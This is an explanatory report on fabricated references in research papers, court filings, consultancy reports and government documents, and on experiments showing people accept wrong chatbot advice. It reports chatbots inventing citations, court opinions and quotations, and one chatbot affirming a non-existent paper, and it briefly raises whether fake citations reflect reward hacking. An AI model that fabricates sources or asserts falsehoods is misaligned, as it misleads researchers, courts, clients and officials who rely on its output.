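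| Archive | Papers checked | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

(The monthly number for PubMed Central appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample to the whole archive.)

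Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for all of 2025. That figure is misleadingly precise, because their data stop in August and they projected the rest of the year by fitting an exponential growth curve. If the monthly count had stayed at its August level, the last four months would have added about 51,000, so probably more than a third of the total is a forecast. They call the total conservative because their matching rules are lenient and they don't count real titles cited with the wrong authors.

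Another large audit found far fewer fabricated references. *The Lancet* published it as a letter in May 2026, and Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led it, described it in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz's team checked about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. At roughly 50 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% comes to more than 1,000 per 10,000 papers in the same archive. Topaz's team had to classify references individually and tried hard to avoid false alarms, so their count should be lower, but it isn't clear that this explains a gap of about twentyfold. Both audits found a steep rise.

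### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references were spread across many papers, with a few in each, rather than concentrated in a few papers that a chatbot wrote almost entirely. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Similarly, 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two false references. Topaz described a more extreme case, a 2025 cancer surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

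A paper may mix real and invented references if its authors asked a chatbot for references and didn't check them all. The mixture makes the invented ones harder to spot, because a reviewer who looks up three references out of fifty will probably find three real papers.

Fabricated references were most common in the social sciences and computer science. The researchers who included them tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and on PubMed Central they had published 27% fewer. Newcomers know the literature less well, so a title that doesn't exist is less likely to look odd to them. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates than papers by large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the draft. By 2025 the affected authors were publishing much more than before and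 had largely caught up with their peers in papers per year.

Many of the supposed authors don't exist either. Names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match anyone who has published. Those that did match usually belonged to prominent people, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Men's names were also somewhat overrepresented. This isn't surprising, because a model trained to imitate text tends to produce the names that occur most often in it. The real references in affected papers also lean towards prominent authors, which checking whether each work exists would not reveal.

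Researchers named in false references may never find out. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation to his own work that looked wrong. The title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports another case, in which the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah S. Richardson, a professor, in March 2026 about a hallucinated citation to Richardson's work.

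### What moderators and reviewers caught

arXiv doesn't have full peer review, but its moderators reject submissions that look unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that 2.2% of their references were fabricated by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

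Moderators may not have looked at the references behind that figure, since they often judge a submission by its title and abstract and turn to the full text only if something seems wrong. Automated screening flags unusual bibliographies, among other things. Moderation catches some fabricated references mostly because they tend to come with other faults.

Journals rarely remove fabricated references from the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Reviewers may not have caught the other 14.7%, since authors also cut and replace references for other reasons when they revise. The sample includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it misses any that editors rejected because of their references.

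Better journals don't offer much protection against false references. In PubMed Central, rates of fabricated references were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no clear trend in between. Russinovich and colleagues found likely fabrications even in award-winning conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three conference series on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied.

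When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the published papers with false references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

### Are chatbots the cause?

None of these audits observed anyone using a chatbot. The case against chatbots is circumstantial, though fairly strong.

The number of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and rose after ChatGPT appeared. The steepest rise began only in mid-2024, though researchers had been using LLMs to help with writing since early 2023. Topaz attributes the delay to publishing, since biomedical papers typically come out 100 to 200 days after submission. This can't be the whole answer, because arXiv papers don't wait for peer review and show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turning point came when chatbots gained web search and research assistants that compile references automatically, which is plausible, but they didn't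 test it.

Fabricated references are also more common where there are more signs of LLM writing. Zhao and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the abstracts of a random 10% of arXiv papers. Across subfields, estimated LLM use had a correlation of 0.441 with the rate of fabricated references, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that rate. A second detection method gave a correlation of 0.363. The link also held between individual papers. But authors in a hurry might use a chatbot for their prose and copy references carelessly from other papers, which would produce a correlation even if none of the false references came from the chatbot.

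People produced false references before chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a 2022 USENIX Security paper that cites a conference paper on "scalable enclaves" that never appeared in the proceedings. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, traces a non-existent education paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar, some apparently from 2019 and 2021. Tay blames typing errors, authors who copy references without reading the works, and mix-ups between similar papers. Once several authors have cited a non-existent paper, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, which makes it look real to the next author.

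Human error of this sort explains the baseline well, but not why the rate suddenly rose above it in four archives with different fields and rules. Copying could still amplify the rise. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the education paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it. Ansari found that one of the false NeurIPS references had already appeared in an early version of another paper, and suggested that a model had learned it in training. Tay doubts that such rare errors influence training much. It seems simpler to suppose that an author or a search tool copied the reference.

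Topaz also mentions changes in indexing, weak checks by journals, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers. Mills probably contribute, but they may well use chatbots too.

Some researchers have described how false references got into their manuscripts. Topaz asked a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference, but still submitted a false one that the chatbot had added. The journal's editor caught it. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported on a psychologist named Atallah, whose published paper contained false references. Atallah had kept the real sources in a reference manager, but each round of AI-assisted redrafting produced hallucinated ones. Atallah deleted some and left others in to verify later, then accidentally submitted the wrong draft.

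Together, this evidence makes chatbots by far the most likely main cause of the increase, though nobody can say exactly how much of it they account for.

Today's models may fabricate fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. Recent models rarely fabricated any, though some still did. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also notes that newer models fabricate less but haven't stopped, and asks whether the remaining cases come from training that rewards answers for looking well supported. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit date from August 2025 or earlier, so its rates don't describe current chatbots. But Topaz's count was high in early 2026, and better models won't remove the false references already in print.

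### How archives, conferences and journals have responded

According to Tay, arXiv now bans authors for one year if their papers plainly contain unchecked AI output, such as invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a statement from the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics on rejecting papers with hallucinated references before review.

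*The Lancet* screens submissions for references that it can't find in databases. Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor there, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal will reject a paper over inappropriate hallucinated references, even after accepting it. If the problem is widespread, the journal may also contact the authors' institution. Kleinert added that current tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic fabrications.

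岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese engineering journal *Science Technology and Engineering* declared fabricated references serious misconduct. The journal will reject or retract affected papers and refuse submissions from every author involved for three to five years, or permanently. It may also inform their employers and funders.

Penalties like these make false alarms more harmful. In the computing education audit, the researchers could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references, so an editor who acted on a program's list alone would have accused many people on weak evidence. Checking every paper's references before publication is cheap, at about four cents a paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, and it gives authors a chance to explain or correct an error.

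The engineering journal's definition of misconduct also covers citing real works for claims they don't contain. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than fabricated ones, but their method can't count them because every title would match a real work.

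## Court filings, consultancy reports and government papers

A false reference can stay in a research paper for years because few readers have reason to look it up, but a lawyer answering an opponent's brief has good reason to check the cases it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, a New York law firm used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. The firm's brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. The lawyers blamed a research subscription that gave them little access to federal cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents.

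When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the firm stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly for failing to check the citations and partly for continuing to defend them. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

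### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in court. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

Charlotin adds a decision to the database when a court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database leaves out any false citation that a judge ignored, that the parties resolved between themselves, or that nobody noticed.

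Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells access to American legal data, downloaded it on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The imbalance is larger in the United Kingdom, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of 100 incidents to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases, so some of the 100 may not involve AI.

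Many cases end in a light penalty or none. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's list from about two weeks of January 2026, 20 record only a warning and nine record no consequence. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. Part of this rise must be real, since many more lawyers now use chatbots, but detection has also improved. Charlotin started looking only in 2025, and readers now send in cases. A judge who has heard of *Mata* will look up a strange citation that might once have passed for a typing error. Charlotin also built PelAIkan, a program that checks references. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief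 contained any hallucinations, and PelAIkan identified at least two.

The count has fallen more recently. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. This is plausible, because newer models fabricate fewer references. But the counts for the latest quarters are incomplete, even where the quarter has ended.

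The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. If courts decided the second-quarter cases at a steady pace, about 1,630 of the cases now listed date from before 17 May. The database had only 1,455 on that day, so Charlotin must have added roughly 175 of them later. More cases from the summer and autumn will probably be added in the same way, so the decline, though it may be real, is likely to shrink.

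Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Lee is more worried, and told the *Guardian* that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts never publish their decisions. These views are compatible, because Charlotin is comparing the cases with all litigation and Lee is comparing them with unrecorded errors. No one knows how many filings contain AI-written text that went unchallenged, so an error rate can't be calculated from either collection.

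### The lawyers who get caught

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study the lawyers in 114 American cases that courts dealt with between June 2023 and October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

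Small practices make up a large share of the American legal profession, so they would fill much of the list even if every firm were equally careless. The list therefore doesn't show that a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain an error. Still, someone working alone has no colleague to check the citations and may not be able to afford a good legal database. Lawyers at large firms make these errors too, as the three at Pinsent Masons did.

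Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinations were most often using chatbots. In Vaquill's count, however, only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool, so the software is unknown in the other 80%. Of those 117, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

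Lawyers have offered many explanations, including heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and misplaced trust in junior staff or co-counsel, according to Pfefferkorn, who draws partly on reporting by the technology site 404 Media. Many of the lawyers hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong. People facing punishment, though, have reason to choose the most forgivable explanation. Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, discovered the false citations before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended Crabill for a year and a day, most of which Crabill could serve as probation.

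The insurer State Farm's side admitted that non-existent authorities had appeared across eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, an outside lawyer for State Farm explained that they had mistakenly believed the AI platform was connected to their firm's subscription to Westlaw, a major legal database, and checked its own citations. If this account is true, a general warning to verify AI output might have achieved little, because the lawyer thought the software had already done so.

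### Two failures at the Crown Prosecution Service

An English prosecutor cited a non-existent case, *R v J*, in a decision to continue prosecuting a child. The error is unusually well documented. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the High Court's judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), and the *Guardian*'s reporting in November.

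On 21 April 2026 the prosecutor wrote up the decision, relying three times on *R v J*, a case that doesn't exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) kept the write-up for more than five months before sending a copy to the boy's lawyers on 7 October. They discovered that the case didn't exist, and by 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement explaining the citation.

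The *Guardian* understands that the prosecutor searched the internet and got an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS told the newspaper that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". The judges made no finding about this, and their judgment doesn't mention AI, so the explanation is likely but unproven. If it's correct, the prosecutor may not have thought of this as using AI. The CPS has a strict policy that requires human checks on AI output, but someone who thinks they are using a search engine could easily overlook it.

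The boy's lawyers disputed the correction too, arguing that *R v JTB*, the 2009 case the prosecutor claimed to have meant, didn't contain the write-up's legal propositions either. According to Rose, the judges instead considered whether the propositions were right in law, whatever their source. Several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. The error made no difference because the propositions were sound, which was partly luck.

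In the other CPS case, the extradition appeal, Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that two invented authorities first appeared in the CPS's grounds for opposing the appeals. A junior barrister then repeated them in another document. The authorities were already before the court at the permission stage, when a judge decides whether an appeal may go ahead, but nobody noticed they were fake.

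As at Pinsent Masons, the second lawyer received the false law from a source that seemed safe. Copying also makes an error look better established, because a later reader finds the same case in two documents by different people. Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the CPS's apology and its assurance that nobody had meant to mislead the court. Legal Futures reports that he still described the episode in his judgment because the consequences could have been serious in other circumstances.

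The CPS cases are part of a wider pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases with AI problems that year. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a senior judge's ruling, which an AI tool had entirely invented.

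### What courts hold lawyers responsible for

Rule 11, which governs filings in American federal trial courts, makes the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it. Judges have applied this to AI by accepting that the use of a tool may explain an error, while still holding that the lawyer had to check. Vaquill quotes several of the 2026 appeal court rulings.

In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an assistant sold by Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Relying on a reputable source can still reduce the blame. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, a declaration cited a criminal case that didn't exist. According to Charlotin, the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, an established legal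 database, and imposed no sanction because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

Courts seem to care at least as much about what lawyers do once somebody questions a citation as about the error itself. In February, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing in it that they had used AI. The court told lawyers who learn of an error to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source".

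In June 2025 the English High Court warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face anything from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, one of the two cases that led to the warning, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on the client's legal research, which the court found extraordinary, since lawyers are supposed to do the research for their clients.

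Some courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a new requirement, apparently Florida's, that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This wording has the advantage of covering false citations from any source, including a web search or a careless colleague. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on only the firm at fault.

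A signed certificate that citations have been checked is only as reliable as the check itself. A lawyer who believes that the software has verified the citations, like the one acting for State Farm, could sign in good faith even if some of them are false.

### Corrections that leave the error in place

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted invented cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup. Penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest figure in the database for an American case involving a lawyer.

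*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that the court ruled on in November 2026. A lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false legal propositions as ordinary text. This makes the error harder to find, because a reader has to understand the case to judge a paraphrase.

Corrections can also introduce new errors. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

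When a cited work turns out not to exist, the author has to check whether the claim it supported is true, which takes far longer than deleting the footnote. The same problem comes up in reports by consultants and governments, where no judge can order the author to check.

### Consultancy reports

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. The department paid 440,000 Australian dollars and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read it and found about 20 errors. Deloitte had cited academic works that didn't exist and quoted a passage that didn't appear in the Federal Court judgment it cited.

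One reference credited Rudge's colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, with a book whose title was well outside Crawford's field. Rudge had never heard of the book and immediately suspected that an AI had made it up. Few other readers could have noticed this. To an official, the footnote would have looked normal because it cited a real professor.

Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to a partial refund, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted. A revised version of the report, published in October 2025, dropped the invented quotation and references and disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o through software licensed by the department. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes were wrong but didn't publicly attribute the errors to the AI, so the claim that the AI caused them is an inference, though a strong one.

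The department said the substance and recommendations of the review hadn't changed. Rudge was unconvinced, because the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to Rudge that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. If an author had based a claim on a real source and only got the footnote wrong, the fix would be to restore the one correct reference.

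Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada. In November 2025 *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan for which the province had paid the firm nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. Some credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written. Deloitte Canada stood by the plan's recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. Even this limited use is risky. If a writer makes a claim first and then asks a chatbot for a source, the chatbot can easily supply a plausible title, and the writer hasn't read anything in the source that might reveal the mistake.

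In June 2026, a major KPMG report on AI was found to contain many AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026). In the same article, GPTZero, the company that scanned the NeurIPS papers, warned about an increase in false citations.

GPTZero advertises its software whenever it publicises an embarrassing report, and Charlotin offers demonstrations of PelAIkan on the page that hosts the database. Any reader can check a finding that a source doesn't exist by searching for the title. The commercial interest matters more for claims about how common such errors are, because a seller can choose which reports to scan and which results to announce. It also matters for claims about the cause. A missing source shows that a reference is false, but showing that a chatbot invented it takes an admission, a transcript or some other trace.

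### Government papers

In May 2025 the White House published *The MAHA Report*, on children's health, on behalf of a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's more than 500 citations were to works that didn't appear to exist. NOTUS contacted some of the supposed authors, and one of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, confirmed that a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to her was not real. Other researchers complained that the commission had cited real papers for conclusions that weren't in them.

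*The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to links. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT or a related tool to gather sources, though it doesn't show who wrote the false entries. The White House described the problem as formatting issues and released a corrected version, and the health department maintained that the substance was unchanged. But citing a study that nobody carried out is more than a formatting issue, because the cited evidence doesn't exist.

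The origin of a false reference can be puzzling. In August 2025 Newfoundland and Labrador published its *Education Accord*, a ten-year plan for schools whose recommendations included the ethical use of AI. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in September that at least 15 of the plan's sources didn't seem to exist. One was a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, attributed to the National Film Board, which had never made it. The same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide that uses made-up works to teach students how to format references.

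A model could have memorised the guide's example entry and reproduced it as a real source, but a person using the guide as a template could also have left it in by accident. With 15 missing sources, AI is the more natural explanation, but this citation alone doesn't settle it. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible citation errors and said it would correct them.

Official papers can also have problems that a search for cited titles won't detect. In one of the 25 English cases that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would get the highest possible sentence and make readers weep. The statement needed no citations. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

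### Why outsiders find the errors

The people who should have caught these errors and the people who did were rarely the same.

| Document | Who had the duty to check | Review that failed | Who found the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | The lawyers who prepared and signed it | Checking before filing, and again after the challenge | The airline's lawyers and the judge |
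| CPS decision citing *R v J* | The prosecutor who wrote it | Confirmation by a senior prosecutor | The boy's lawyers |
| Deloitte Australia's welfare report | Deloitte | The firm's review and the department's acceptance | An academic in a related field |
| *The MAHA Report* | The commission | Government review before publication | Journalists and the supposed authors |
| *Education Accord* | The report's authors | Review before publication | Outside readers and journalists |

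In most of these organisations a second person approved the document, or at least had the chance to read it. But a senior colleague usually checks a draft's argument and tone, and assumes that the writer has read the sources. An opposing lawyer has to read a cited case to answer the argument based on it, in the hope of showing that the case means something else, and so soon discovers if the case doesn't exist.

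Opponents also gain from finding a mistake. In a lawsuit, finding one may win the case or at least damage the other side's credibility, whereas a consultant's colleague who finds one the night before the deadline faces more work and an awkward conversation.

Readers of public reports have less at stake, but there are many more of them, and some know things that the reviewers don't. Rudge, for example, knew what a colleague wrote about, and Keyes could recall their own papers. If 300 people read a report and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing a false reference, the probability that at least one notices is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Three internal reviewers with the same 1% chance would find it about 3% of the time. Internal reviewers are presumably better than that, but each of the three would need a chance of more than 60% to match the 300 readers.

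Another explanation is that when a reviewer catches a false citation before publication, the author deletes it and nobody hears about it. Only errors that survive review can become court cases or news stories, so outsiders will seem to find nearly all of them, however good internal review is. These cases show how reviews fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The same reasoning suggests that more errors go unreported in work that outsiders are unlikely to check. Much consultancy work goes to a single client who never publishes it, so outside readers like Rudge never see the footnotes. Some court applications, such as the one from Pinsent Masons, have no opponent to check the citations. In other cases, the opponent has no lawyer. A tenant who receives a landlord's brief citing six cases may not know that all six could be invented, or where to look them up.

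## What people do when the chatbot is wrong

Court records can't show how often people accept a chatbot's errors, so researchers test this in experiments. They set a task with known answers, make some of the chatbot's advice wrong, and compare people who saw that advice with people who saw correct advice or none. In all the main experiments, people who saw wrong advice did worse than people who saw correct advice, and they usually did worse than people without a chatbot when the researchers tested such a group. It is less clear how often this happens at work, where errors are rarer and people can look things up.

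### Caseworkers and food stamps

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary office work. The researchers tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules of SNAP, the American food aid programme once called food stamps. Caseworkers help people apply for benefits from a dozen or more programmes, so few know any one set of rules thoroughly. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on mistakes found in official audits of SNAP.

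A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. OpenAI's models had written these suggestions in advance, and experts on the programme had helped pick the most plausible wrong ones. This let the researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of their answers |
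| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises earlier research on automation suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. These chatbots probably still helped because the caseworkers knew so little about the questions. Someone who would be right 49% of the time on their own can gain from advice that is right 60% of the time.

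The averages hide what a single wrong suggestion did. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where the control group scored 75% and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. (Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that fall is uncertain.)

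These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot has to be to avoid lowering scores on average. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so a chatbot would have to be right five times out of six to break even. On the hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points, while a wrong one could take away at most 22, because the control group scored only 22%. A chatbot that was right one time in three would therefore do no harm on average on those questions. A worker who asks a chatbot about things they already know well can lose much more from a wrong answer than they can gain from a correct one.

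The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. The bottom row shows that they scored 76% when every suggestion was correct, so they rejected more than a fifth of the correct suggestions. On hard questions they scored only 65% even when the chatbot was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and expect it to become the bigger problem as chatbots improve. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar pattern with older kinds of automation, where people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as they should.

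The same caseworkers trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. They agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with excellent ones. Some caseworkers tended to agree and others didn't, and years of experience made little difference. The median time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, which left little time to weigh the advice against what they knew.

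Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google, policy manuals or other chatbots during the test, though at work they could have looked up the rule.

### Doctors who had taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

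Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

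The doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors with flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed group got bad advice in only three. If that advice did no harm in the other three, the gap in the affected cases was twice as large, about 23 points before adjustment.

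All the doctors had taken the course and could use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Automation bias or just bad information?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial may only have measured the ordinary effect of bad information, and that uniform skepticism is the wrong remedy.

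The first objection is fair. A doctor who consulted a textbook with three wrong entries would probably score lower too, but that wouldn't be evidence of a bias towards textbooks. To show automation bias, the trial would have had to measure how much the doctors checked, not just their final scores. Many of the experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues have the same gap.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing people the same error and changing only what they believe about its source. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment that did this with more than 1,300 teachers. The teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI system had made it. Bad information can't explain that difference, because the error was the same. But deciding whether to overrule a grade isn't much like asking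 a chatbot for a diagnosis, and the teachers may also have assumed that software at least treats every pupil alike. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI, which the trial with the doctors does not.

The objection about remedies matters more in practice, and the caseworkers' results support it. Nava, which built a chatbot for these caseworkers, has one that got 85% of the study's questions right. On the 35 questions above, caseworkers with a chatbot that accurate would score about 65% (0.85 × 73% + 0.15 × 20%). If a warning made them ignore the chatbot altogether, they would be back at 38%.

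Doctors can also do worse than the chatbot they are using. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an earlier randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Telling those doctors to be more skeptical would have done little to help, because people need a way to tell which answers are wrong, and general trust or distrust of chatbots doesn't give them one.

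### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

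In three experiments with 1,372 people in total, participants solved seven such puzzles, and most could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

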